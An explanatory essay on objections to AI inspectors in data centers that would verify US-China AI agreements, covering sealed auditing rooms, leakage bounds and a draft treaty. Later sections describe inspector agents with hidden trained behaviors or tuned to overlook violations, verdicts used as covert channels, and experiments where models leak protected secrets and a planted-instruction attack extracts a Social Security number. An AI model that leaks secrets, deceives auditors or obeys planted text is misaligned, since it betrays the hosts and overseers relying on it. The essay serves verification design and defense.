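# Sovereignty and national-security objections to foreign-trusted AI inspectors in data centers

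## What a foreign-trusted AI inspector would do, and why a state might refuse it

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines records or workloads inside a data center and reports whether the operator has kept agreed rules. Researchers have proposed using AI inspectors for agreements between rival states on the most advanced AI, where each government would want proof of the other's compliance but would not want the other's officials inside its data centers. The host is the state or company that runs the data center, and the inspecting party is the state or international body that wants the proof. An inspector is foreign-trusted when the inspecting party, and not only the host, relies on its verdict because that party helped build it, has checked it or has some control over it.

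Much of the other vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control. In an on-site inspection, people or installed equipment do the checking from inside the host's territory or facility. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which need no help from the host. Collateral information is anything an inspection reveals beyond what it was meant to check.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and to let each other check their data centers. A training run is the long calculation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces an AI model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, describes how such a deal might work. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records.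 A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would ask for managed access, meaning inspection under limits that the host may set, such as shrouded equipment or closed rooms.

The deal would let both governments continue AI development but give each enough warning that the other could not surprise it. Daley cautions that a government has no reason to announce its runs if it believes a small lead will harden into a lasting monopoly, and that no inspection technology will change its mind. The discussion below assumes that both governments want the deal if they can get it safely.

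### What the inspecting party would have to see

A large training cluster is hard to hide because it draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a narrow chip supply chain. Finding one is therefore easier than checking whether a run inside it stayed below the threshold. For that check, Daley expects a monitor to ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the traffic between them and the training workload itself.

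In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspecting party's job into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the inspecting party must confirm that the model came out of the computation the host declared and has the properties the host claims. For undeclared computing, it must confirm that known data centers have no unexplained use, and that nobody is running a hidden data center or a scattered collection of chips large enough to matter.

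Inspecting known data centers would be a kind of bookkeeping. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes the method. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspecting party tests it, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so if tested records cover 7 million, only the remaining 200,000 are in dispute.

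Checking training records by rerunning part of the training is intrusive because the inspector needs the code, the data and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. An inspector who copied the weights would have the model.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think that without inspectors, a state can use satellites and intelligence agencies to see the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power. They do not think it can reliably learn what the rival's chips are calculating. Hacking and espionage may well reveal important facts, but not a steady and complete record of every computation in every data center. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to other evidence.

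Power consumption looks more promising, since training a model loads the chips differently from ordinary use. But Scher and Thiergart expect it to be a weak guide when the operator is a state trying to deceive, because the host can disguise the pattern and other power-intensive work in the same building can obscure it. Advances in distributed training also let many data centers act as one, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward rather than look for suspicious buildings. Baker and colleagues' scheme does use power meters, to check whether the declared workloads account for the total power used. But those meters sit inside the facility, and someone still has to test the declarations.

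The underlying difficulty is that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that no team in the country is doing forbidden work, it has to provide a great deal of evidence about permitted work. Harack and colleagues argue that the finite supply of chips makes this somewhat easier, because each chip-hour accounted for leaves fewer for cheating. However, accounting for those hours requires inspectors to look at the permitted work.

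### The machine as a way out

The AI inspector is meant to let foreign parties check a data center without seeing its data themselves. It would read everything the bookkeeping requires inside the facility and send out only a single verdict. The operators could then erase that copy of the inspector and everything it had read.

In a report dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart briefly propose having AI systems do large amounts of work on sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. They call this "AI-powered zero-knowledge work". Their example is an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design jointly and use to test each other's models in a data center both trust. Like a human tester, the bot would probe a model and change tactics as it went. Because both countries helped design it, each could believe that it was competent and had no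 hidden function for leaking secrets.

A second version in the same report is closer to a filter. Country X writes a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, and country Y must run it on all inputs and outputs of its AI systems. Y can confirm that the classifier can send back only a few words' worth of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart guess that it would add less than a tenth to the cost of running the models. The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, since serious cheating would take many queries and one confirmed detection would be enough.

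Scher and Thiergart want to hide the classifier's workings from Y, the host, so that Y cannot learn to evade it. Y would therefore have to let an opaque foreign program read its most sensitive traffic. Because the classifier will make mistakes, people must also review the queries it flags. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee do this on computers with no outside connection, but people would then be reading the host's secrets again.

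They rate the general idea as of medium feasibility and one to four years away. They warn that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that models need to become much harder to manipulate with crafted inputs. They also use "zero-knowledge" loosely. In cryptography, the term means a procedure that proves a claim while revealing nothing else, under stated assumptions, whereas an AI system that promises discretion offers no proof that it will do so.

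In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) makes the simplest case for preferring software to human inspectors. People remember what they notice, but programmers can write code that stores and transmits only what the task requires, and every party can examine that code down to the byte. He points to a recent demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on data that none of them wanted to reveal.

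The argument holds better for ordinary programs than for AI inspectors. A large model's behavior depends on its weights, and reviewers cannot tell how it will behave by examining billions of numbers. A sounder version of the argument is that reviewers can examine the ordinary code around the model, which controls its inputs, limits its output to one verdict and deletes the rest. Whether those controls hold depends on the hardware beneath them, and Harack himself is not confident that today's commercial protections would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them.

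An inspector's verdicts can also leak information. A single pass or fail reveals very little, but an agreement would produce a long series of them. Daley points out that a run of attestations can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that an intelligence agency can combine it with satellite images, hiring and power data. The host must also consider what a rival's future systems may extract from stored answers.

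### Who objects, and to what

Governments and companies have four main reasons to turn such an inspector away.

1. Espionage. The host's intelligence and security services suspect that inspection is a cover for collecting secrets. In a data center a rival could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are, which is useful for sabotage as well as for analysis.
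2. Exposure of military work. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies worry about this even if the inspector is perfectly honest, because the same cluster may serve them and commercial customers. They would also rather not have a rival know where all their chips are.
3. Loss of trade secrets. This is the objection of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and of cloud providers and chip makers. They fear for their weights, code, data and training methods, and their competitors are often in the inspecting country.
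4. Approval at home. Legislators, officials and agencies whose consent the deal needs can refuse it. In the host country they say that inspection goes too far, and in the inspecting country that it does not go far enough.

These objections overlap, since a stolen model is both a commercial and a military loss. But the distinction between espionage and exposure still matters because they have different remedies. Good evidence that the inspector has no hidden functions helps answer the espionage objection, but it does little to satisfy a general who does not want a foreign-trusted system near the work at all, even one that behaves as intended. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, suggest a low-tech remedy for exposure, which is to build AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. That helps with new construction but not with a cluster that already does both commercial and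 military work.

Harack and colleagues suspect that protections strong enough to satisfy armies and intelligence agencies would usually satisfy companies too. That seems right about the technology but less obviously right about incentives, since a government may accept some risk to a company's secrets to get an agreement that doesn't benefit the company.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

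The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general form of the problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, though rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they rarely agree is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its good faith can open its territory to the other side. They ask why states so seldom do this.

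"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that a viable deal must make cheating visible enough to deter it without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the two requirements conflict badly enough, no level of monitoring satisfies both, and bargaining over the details of access does not help.

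Coe and Vaynman make this precise in a model of two states, one that might arm and one that watches. In a deal without inspections, the state that might arm has no reason to cheat as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[W − V] − k

The right-hand side is the incentive to make a secret effort. The effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W, V is the value to a state of having been caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the deterrent. S is the surplus that the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most that the watching state can withhold. That state can withhold the surplus only if it learns of the effort, either because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious or because intelligence detects a failed attempt, which happens with probability τ.

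Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. In the model, this can make the deal fail because the watching state may break the agreement to use what it learned. The host foresees this and refuses access.

Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm and both submit to monitoring, so the argument also applies to a reciprocal American-Chinese deal. However, their model assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never reports cheating that did not happen. An AI inspector could make both errors, and the inequality leaves out the harm of a false accusation between nuclear powers.

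Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The interwar period is the clearest case. France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear that inspectors would discover how weak its own forces were. The most successful agreements of the period covered only the building of large warships, which navies could count through ordinary espionage. The superpowers did accept some inspections during the Cold War, where they judged the risk to be mild, which fits the theory.

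The theory also bears on the fourth objection. Older scholarship often treated domestic politics as the chief obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition mostly results from each side refusing the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Daley thinks doubts at home also drive demands for more intrusive access.

The severity of the conflict depends on the technology. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. An inspector must look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and sees more that is unrelated to the treaty when the technology is more deeply integrated. Missile silos pose little difficulty on either count, but biotechnology is difficult on both. The conflict is worst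 where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as in a biotechnology plant full of commercial secrets, where a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

Daley places AI data centers uneasily between the two. It may be more exact to say that they are like silos because satellites can find them, but like fermenters because the same chips can run a chatbot, intelligence analysis or an undeclared training run.

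Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the method reveals beyond the question at hand, and how much the other side's spies already know. There might be no trade-off at all if a mechanism demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else, or exposed only what a rival had already found out. They judge that workable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they study, though not without a year or more of preparation. An AI inspector aims to reduce how much is revealed, while the information itself remains as sensitive as before.

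### An example with invented numbers

As a rule of thumb, the chance of detection times the host's loss from being caught must exceed its gain from cheating, and the harm from what inspection exposes must be less than the agreement is worth to the host. To use invented numbers, suppose a forbidden training run is worth 40 points to the host, it would lose 80 if caught, and the agreement is worth 30. The chance of detection must then be above 50%, and the harm from exposure must be below 30 points.

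| Access the host grants | Chance of detection | Chance × cost of being caught (must exceed 40) | Harm from exposure (must stay below 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the rival relies on satellites and spies | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| Chip counts | 25% | 20 | 10 |
| Chip counts, network traffic and power logs | 40% | 32 | 25 |
| Everything, including workloads | 80% | 64 | 65 |

Only full access deters cheating, and full access harms the host more than the agreement benefits it. Intermediate access fails too, because deterrence requires a detection chance above 50%, and if the values change evenly between the last two rows, the harm at that point has already reached 35.

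If an AI inspector sees everything in the facility, the chance of detection is 80%, and the harm falls to, say, 5, to account for whatever its verdicts reveal. Both requirements are comfortably met as long as each side trusts the machine. If the host suspects that the machine secretly passes on all it reads, the expected harm rises back toward 65, and the host should refuse once it thinks the probability of that is above about 42%. If the inspecting party suspects that the host has rigged the machine to always report "pass", deterrence fails once it thinks the probability of that is above 37.5%.

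These margins look generous only because the secrets in the example are modest. If a complete leak would lose the host 1,000 points, as it might where military work shares the cluster, the host should refuse unless it thinks the probability of a leak is below about one in forty. Nobody can measure that probability, so security agencies will estimate it from what they know of the other side's abilities, and they have good reason to be pessimistic. Designers also can't reduce the host's suspicion of leaks and the other side's suspicion of cheating independently. Hiding the inspector's tests from the host makes them harder to cheat, but it also makes it harder for the host to check what the inspector is doing with the host's secrets.

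## Two designs for inspecting AI data centers, tested against the objections

Two proposals from 2026 differ in how much the inspecting party would learn. In whole-lab inspection, foreign officials would work inside AI companies and use AI to help them read almost everything. They would learn a great deal, though the proposal's defenders argue that rivals would learn most of it anyway. In a sealed auditing environment, computers from both sides would check samples of the host's work in a guarded room inside the host's building. Only a short, agreed result would leave the room, in an attempt to keep the inspecting party from learning anything else.

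### Whole-lab inspection

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Sceptics answer that a slowdown deal with China must wait for monitoring equipment that protects secrets and withstands a hostile state, which could take years to develop. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers the following week, argues that governments could monitor a deal now with human inspectors.

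American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to frontier AI developers in each other's countries, working alongside staff in laboratories and data centers, questioning employees and examining hardware. They could also read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, so they would see roughly what a company's head of security sees, but they couldn't run or change anything. According to AI Frontiers, this access would be easy to set up because most AI companies already log experiments in detail and record what employees type and see on screen.

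Inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside AI systems that they trust, to read through the company's data and flag possible violations for a person to review. A company could tune its own agents to overlook violations, so the inspecting party has little reason to rely on them. AI Frontiers doesn't say where an outside system would run. If it runs in the inspecting country, the company has to send its files there. If it runs on the company's machines, the inspecting party needs some assurance that nobody has altered it.

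In exchange for the host's loss of privacy, inspectors can check compliance with vague rules. For example, no meter can detect whether a host is breaking a rule that forbids AI systems from doing AI research on their own. An inspector can look at the jobs using the most computing power, ask what they are for and read the messages in which people planned them. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised. They could read the datasets used in post-training, the further training that adapts a model after its main run, and allow work on medicine while forbidding work that makes the model more capable in general.

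Inspectors inside known companies would not find a secret project elsewhere. To find one, the AI Frontiers proposal, like Scher and Thiergart's, would track chips from the factory, using production and sales records that the few large chip makers would have to hand over.

### Would rivals steal the secrets anyway?

In reply to the espionage objection, AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets but argues that this would not change much, because secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks or plant spyware in hardware on its way to the data center. On this view, if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon match its methods, with or without inspection.

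The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Only the harm that inspection adds to what spies would do anyway counts against an agreement. In the invented example in the section above, full access did the host 65 points of harm and the agreement was worth 30. If the rival would have inflicted more than about 54% of those 65 points by spying, inspection adds less than 30 and the host should accept the agreement.

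Nobody knows the real percentage, but assuming that it is high weakens the case for inspectors, because foreign spies who already saw nearly everything inside a laboratory could tell whether it was keeping the agreement. Spies could still steal most of a laboratory's methods without being able to tell whether it was complying, since stealing a method takes one good copy, while proving that nothing forbidden happened takes a complete record. In that case, the rival lacks a complete record today, and inspection would supply one continuously, with the company's cooperation.

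An inspector could remember a training technique and describe it later, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of model weights. Whole-lab inspection does not require inspectors to hold a copy of the weights, so a host could lock them away and still grant the other access. This is a better answer than the one in AI Frontiers, which lists models among the things that spies can already steal. If weights are that easy to steal, letting a rival's staff near the hardware makes it easier still, and a single theft would give the rival the finished model.

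The reply also gets weaker as a company's security improves. AI Frontiers concedes that companies could close the obvious gaps but says that keeping out a determined state would remain enormously difficult. It gives reasons but doesn't estimate how much leaks. Developers' complaints about theft, and about rivals who train models on their models' answers, suggest that secrets do leak. But a company that takes security seriously divides its secrets so that few employees see more than a part. An inspector with read-only access to everything would be an insider who could see more than almost anyone on the staff. Anybody who hacked the inspector's account could see just as much, so the companies with the most to protect would lose the most by agreeing to inspection.

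None of this applies to military work. Classified projects are not on a company's chat system, and the claim that commercial secrets leak does not show that defence secrets do. In the online discussion that followed, a critic argued that the national-security establishment would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology, and that inspectors would not see a classified site. A defender of the proposal replied that hidden sites matter only if they hold a significant number of chips, which tracking the chip supply can rule out. The defender added that if a government closed a known site to inspectors, its rival could respond with coercion, up to sabotage, without knowing what the site was for. The defender compared this to the treatment of nuclear enrichment plants.

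That comparison is not reassuring, because the United States and China can each retaliate in ways that a country with a small enrichment program cannot. It also strengthens the objection. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could still slow AI development by sabotaging suppliers or corrupting training runs. An inspector who had spent a year in the host's data centers would know where such an attack would do the most damage. A defence ministry that considers the inspections and the sabotage together has good grounds to keep the inspectors out.

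Whole-lab inspection still has advantages, since it needs no new technology and suits rules that call for judgement. A government frightened enough of what its rival is building might accept the loss of its companies' secrets, and perhaps both governments would be most afraid at the same time, a hope expressed in AI Frontiers. But this is only a reason to think the agreement might be worth a very large sacrifice.

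### The sealed auditing environment, step by step

Cankaya tries to lower the price in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI's technical governance team that he presents as a draft for specialists to critique. He assumes a worst case in which the host is a government conspiring with all its companies to break the rules, and the inspecting party is another such alliance that wants to steal weights, code and data.

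Suppose an agreement allows a data center to run only approved models and forbids certain uses. When a customer sends a question to a chatbot there, the check would go like this.

1. Everything that enters or leaves a group of perhaps a few hundred chips crosses a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies traffic. The customer's question and the answer pass the tap along with file transfers and other customers' traffic.
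2. The tap turns each block of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the block changes and that does not show what the block contained. It signs the hashes and sends them to the inspecting party. Cankaya wants the tap to consist of fixed circuits with no software, so that there is almost nothing to hack.
3. The host receives a copy of the outgoing hashes, recomputes them from its own record of the traffic and so confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic itself and writes a log of what each stretch of it was.
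4. At any later time, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random and sends them back as a challenge, over a link that carries data one way only.
5. The host puts the matching traffic, with the model and its settings, into a sealed room in its own building. Computers there check that the traffic fits the hashes, then run the calculation again. If the model reproduces the customer's answer exactly, the host told the truth about which model gave it.
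6. Software in the room then judges whether the work was allowed. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Both sides receive the same copy.

Step 5 requires exact repetition, but AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. Cankaya argues that the host can solve this by recording the type of chip, the software versions, how the model was spread across chips and the number of requests handled together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment while a model is answering questions.

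The AI inspector appears in step 6. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether a conversation was helping someone run a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya would have language models, which he calls inspector agents, read the reconstructed work and make these decisions. As the agents improve, they can also recheck old records, so a cheater would have to fool future versions too. In one prototype he cites, Hausenloy and Li gave recorded chip measurements to the language model Claude and had it judge whether the chips were training a model or running one. Cankaya lists as open problems how often such agents misjudge and how easily planted text can sway them.

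Checking a sample is enough because the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center. If a fraction p of the work breaks the rules, n random checks catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a thousand checks find no violations, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the work broke the rules. A thousand checks would almost certainly catch violations that made up 1% of the work, but would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing violations that made up 0.1%.

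A host that cannot produce the traffic behind a hash has clearly failed the check, but a replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because someone may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya points out that if glitches are common, a host can dismiss real evidence as a glitch, while an agreement that treats every glitch as cheating will not last. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, with gradually increasing disclosure, but does not work out the procedure.

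Much of this exists only on paper. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a meeting in Berkeley where about 40 people agreed on the outline of a minimal system and began planning small demonstrations. They found that the system might conflict with the strictest security standards for AI companies on encrypted traffic inside the data center, and they discussed workarounds. They also concluded that China has essentially no research community working on AI treaties and verification, which is a problem for a design that both sides would need to check. The design is further along for running models than for training them. Monitoring a training run might require either extending the tapped perimeter around the whole cluster or using taps that can keep up with the far heavier traffic between chips.

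### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Decades of attempts to build electronics that two rival states both trust have produced only very simple devices, and Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying. In his design, each side trusts only its own computers. The sealed room holds at least three, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party, with parts from separate suppliers. All receive the same data, so if the inspecting party's computer adds something extra to its answer, or the host's computer wrongly reports a pass, that answer will not match the others.

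The only parts both sides must examine are simple ones that carry or block light. A splitter, for instance, can be two fused glass fibers, which an inspector can check under a microscope. The host's equipment also receives each outgoing message and resends it at a batched or randomized time, so that nobody can hide a signal in the timing or color of the light. A splitter then returns a copy to the inspecting party's device, which confirms that the host did not alter the message.

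Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, and neither side can guarantee that those chips are trustworthy. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer that its owner trusts sends the inputs to a fast chip but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply a similar idea to the AI chips themselves. Two rival blocs would each design a security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, so they suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the protection for the other's chips, but would exclude the security processor, because a bloc that deliberately left flaws in it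 might be able to restrict its rival's chips. That would threaten sovereignty more directly than spying does. Cankaya's design avoids this threat because it only listens to the cables. His taps could also be added to existing data centers, while Aarne and Petrie's approach requires new hardware.

Matching outputs show that the computers worked properly, but not whether the inspector agent they ran can be trusted. If all three run the same agent and someone has trained a hidden behavior into it, all three will reproduce that behavior and agree. Cankaya lists the detection of hidden behaviors as unsolved. If each side brings its own agent instead, honest differences of judgement become a problem. Two agents that agree on 99% of cases would disagree about ten times in a thousand checks, and each disagreement stops the result and starts an investigation. Two rivals could probably agree on a simple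 rule, such as a list of approved models, well before they agreed on an agent to judge how people use those models.

A strict cryptographic zero-knowledge proof of what the host's chips calculated could make the foreign computer in the room unnecessary. Cankaya treats this as a fallback until the methods need less computation. In one demonstration, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 words or word fragments took 803 seconds on one chip. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 1,000 a day would take ten chips, a tiny share of a large data center's total. But leading models are much larger, and somebody would still have to decide whether the proven calculation was permitted.

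### How much a verdict can carry

The sealed room protects the host only if very little can get out of it. Suppose the protections have failed and a rival secretly controls the inspector, which can see everything and chooses its verdicts to spell out a message. Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so 1,000 verdicts a day can leak at most 1,000 bits.

At 1,000 bits a day, leaking a terabyte of model weights (8 trillion bits) through an inspector's verdicts would take about 22 million years, which is a strong answer to the fear that an inspector could steal a model this way. But a 10-kilobyte secret (80,000 bits), about four pages of text and enough to describe a new training method, would leak in 80 days. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about six hours. A rival that had already copied the encrypted files could then use the key to read them, which is a good reason for Cankaya's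 rule that confidential data should not leave the building even in encrypted form.

The limits depend on how the two sides arrange the verdicts, as the following table shows.

| What leaves the room | Most it can carry per day | 256-bit key | 10-kilobyte secret | Terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers with four options each | 2,000 bits | 3 hours | 40 days | 11 million years |
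| 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts | 1,000 bits | 6 hours | 80 days | 22 million years |
| 1,000 verdicts that the host also computes, with one unexplained fault allowed | about 10 bits | 26 days | 22 years | 2.2 billion years |
| One verdict for the whole day | 1 bit | 256 days | 219 years | 22 billion years |

The third row is closest to Cankaya's design. The host's own computer must agree with each verdict, so the inspector cannot choose its answers freely, but it can malfunction on purpose. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit and wants the parties to agree on a maximum rate. The count should probably be higher. If the inspecting party can see which of the day's 1,000 checks failed, one fault can point to any of them. Including the option of no fault, that makes 1,001 possible messages, or just under 10 bits.

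A single daily verdict leaks the least information but makes false alarms a bigger problem. If there are 1,000 checks a day and each fails by accident once in a thousand times, about 63% of days would contain at least one accidental failure, and the verdict for the whole day would be "fail". More checks make cheating easier to catch, but if each check has its own verdict, each one gives a corrupt inspector another bit for leaking information.

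These figures are upper limits on the quantity of information, but even one bit can be valuable. For example, one bit is enough to answer whether a site is training a model for submarine detection. An inspecting party that can freely choose twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a million. The host therefore needs a say in which questions the software answers, which is why Cankaya allows for both sides to sign each program before the room runs it. The hashes hide the content of the traffic, but their number shows how busy the site is. Cankaya writes that, for the sealed room, there is "practically no tolerance for leakage" to the inspecting party, and that a handful of bits could matter.

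### Can a language model keep a secret?

The calculation assumes a malicious inspector. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that an honest inspector would also leak information if allowed to write more than a verdict.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word and asked for a short story that didn't mention it or hint at it. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across 420 trials for each model, the guesser was right 79% of the time on stories by Llama 4 and 78% on stories by Claude Opus 4.6. The secret word never appeared in a story, but a model with the secret "lighthouse" might write about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

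Telling a model to avoid every association with the word made it write conspicuously about other things. The guesser then usually picked the wrong story, so anyone who reversed its answers could recover most of the information. With GPT-5.4 the guesser was right only 9% of the time, so the reversed answers would be right 91% of the time.

The most relevant result for inspection is that short jokes leaked nothing. Guessers scored between 46% and 55%, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The models had stopped making choices that the secret could influence, and limiting a verdict to a fixed list also removes such choices. Holtzman and West found almost no leakage in the smallest models they tested, but leakage increased sharply in larger ones.

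In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested secrets that look more like passwords. They gave eight commercial models a random number, told them never to reveal it, and then gave them ordinary, unrelated tasks. For each model and length of number, they used 1,000 different secrets and collected ten responses to each prompt. They trained a small decoder on most of this output and tested it on the rest. When asked directly for the number, all eight models refused every time.

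The decoder recovered two-digit numbers perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. The decoder did no better than chance on numbers of four or more digits from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. These are the best results from many combinations of prompt and decoder, and the attacker must know the secret's length.

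Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to the model avoiding the number it is protecting, which leaves a gap that becomes visible over many responses. Longer instructions made the leak worse. With a one-line order to keep the secret, the decoder did no better than chance on Opus, but with a detailed confidentiality policy it got 64% of digits right. Without an instruction naming a particular thing to protect, there was no signal to decode. A host's first instinct would be to give an inspector a list of what it must never reveal, which could make leaks more likely.

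Fairoze and colleagues also tested an attack in which planted instructions make the model encode the secret in some feature of its output. Against a realistic personal assistant built on Opus, the attack recovered all nine digits of a Social Security number in about 74% of attempts. An inspecting party that could write the inspector's instructions on its own would be in a similar position, and would also have a copy of the model to practise on.

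Neither experiment involved an inspector, a data center or anything as large as a training method. Both used models that newer ones have since surpassed, but both teams found that more capable models tended to leak more, so I would be surprised if newer models leaked nothing. To prevent leaks from the sealed room, the inspector should choose its answer from a short list and explain nothing. Hausenloy and Li's prototype also returns a confidence level and the evidence for its verdict, which would help a human reviewer but would give it more ways to leak secrets.

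A "fail" verdict causes trouble because the inspecting party will want to know the reason before it accuses a rival of cheating, and the host will want to defend itself. Cankaya would release only the hashes of the suspicious records, so that both sides know which records to examine. People would then have to examine them, which is also the weak point of Scher and Thiergart's classifier.

### Military work in the same building

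In a cluster that serves both commercial customers and the military, random sampling would send some classified work to the sealed room, where a computer built by a rival would read it. The host could exempt records by labeling them classified, but the computer could check a label only by reading the record, so a host could hide a forbidden training run by labeling it classified.

The sealed design also needs a foreign presence around the machines. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, who enters the data center, and which devices they touch. The inspecting party would install sensors that detect unusual radio signals and sound but can send it only an alarm, and inspectors would periodically examine randomly chosen equipment. These measures are meant to prevent cheating, and none involves reading the host's data. But to a security service, they look like the equipment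 and access a foreign intelligence agency would most want.

The usual answer is to keep defence computing in separate buildings and open only the commercial ones. How well this works depends on how many chips are in the closed buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them would reach the limit in two years, 100 in about four months, and 10,000 in 28 hours.

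So closed sites are tolerable only if they are small, because a large one would defeat the purpose of the agreement. The draft allows at most the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An army that wanted more would have to accept monitoring. A higher limit might be easier to negotiate, perhaps with a rule that closed sites may only run existing models, but someone would have to check that too.

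A military site can protect classified work from hackers with an air gap, meaning it has no connection to other networks. But the sealed design needs to send hashes to the inspecting party, and a cable to a rival government would break the air gap. A courier could carry the hashes out instead, after the host had checked them. The foreign-made taps would still be on the army's network, though, and a defence ministry seems unlikely to accept those without a very strong reason.

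### The inspection articles of the draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies on human inspectors at first. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips while researchers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

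Article III sets up an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site under suspicion, and takes every decision to act by consensus. Together, these provisions would let either government block a challenge inspection of its own territory. That largely meets the sovereignty objection, but it could prevent the inspections that would matter most in a dispute. The paper expects both countries to continue gathering intelligence and checking compliance independently, so a refusal would at least be visible and would presumably count as evidence.

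Article IV allows training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Before such a run, the host must report it to a technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. Reviewers can work at the training site, where the files they open are logged and the material is protected against copying. American and Chinese inspectors must then be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes.

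This gives a foreign official a veto over what a company may train in its own country, which is more power than any inspector needs to check compliance. The draft softens this by letting the technical body exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless a Council member objects.

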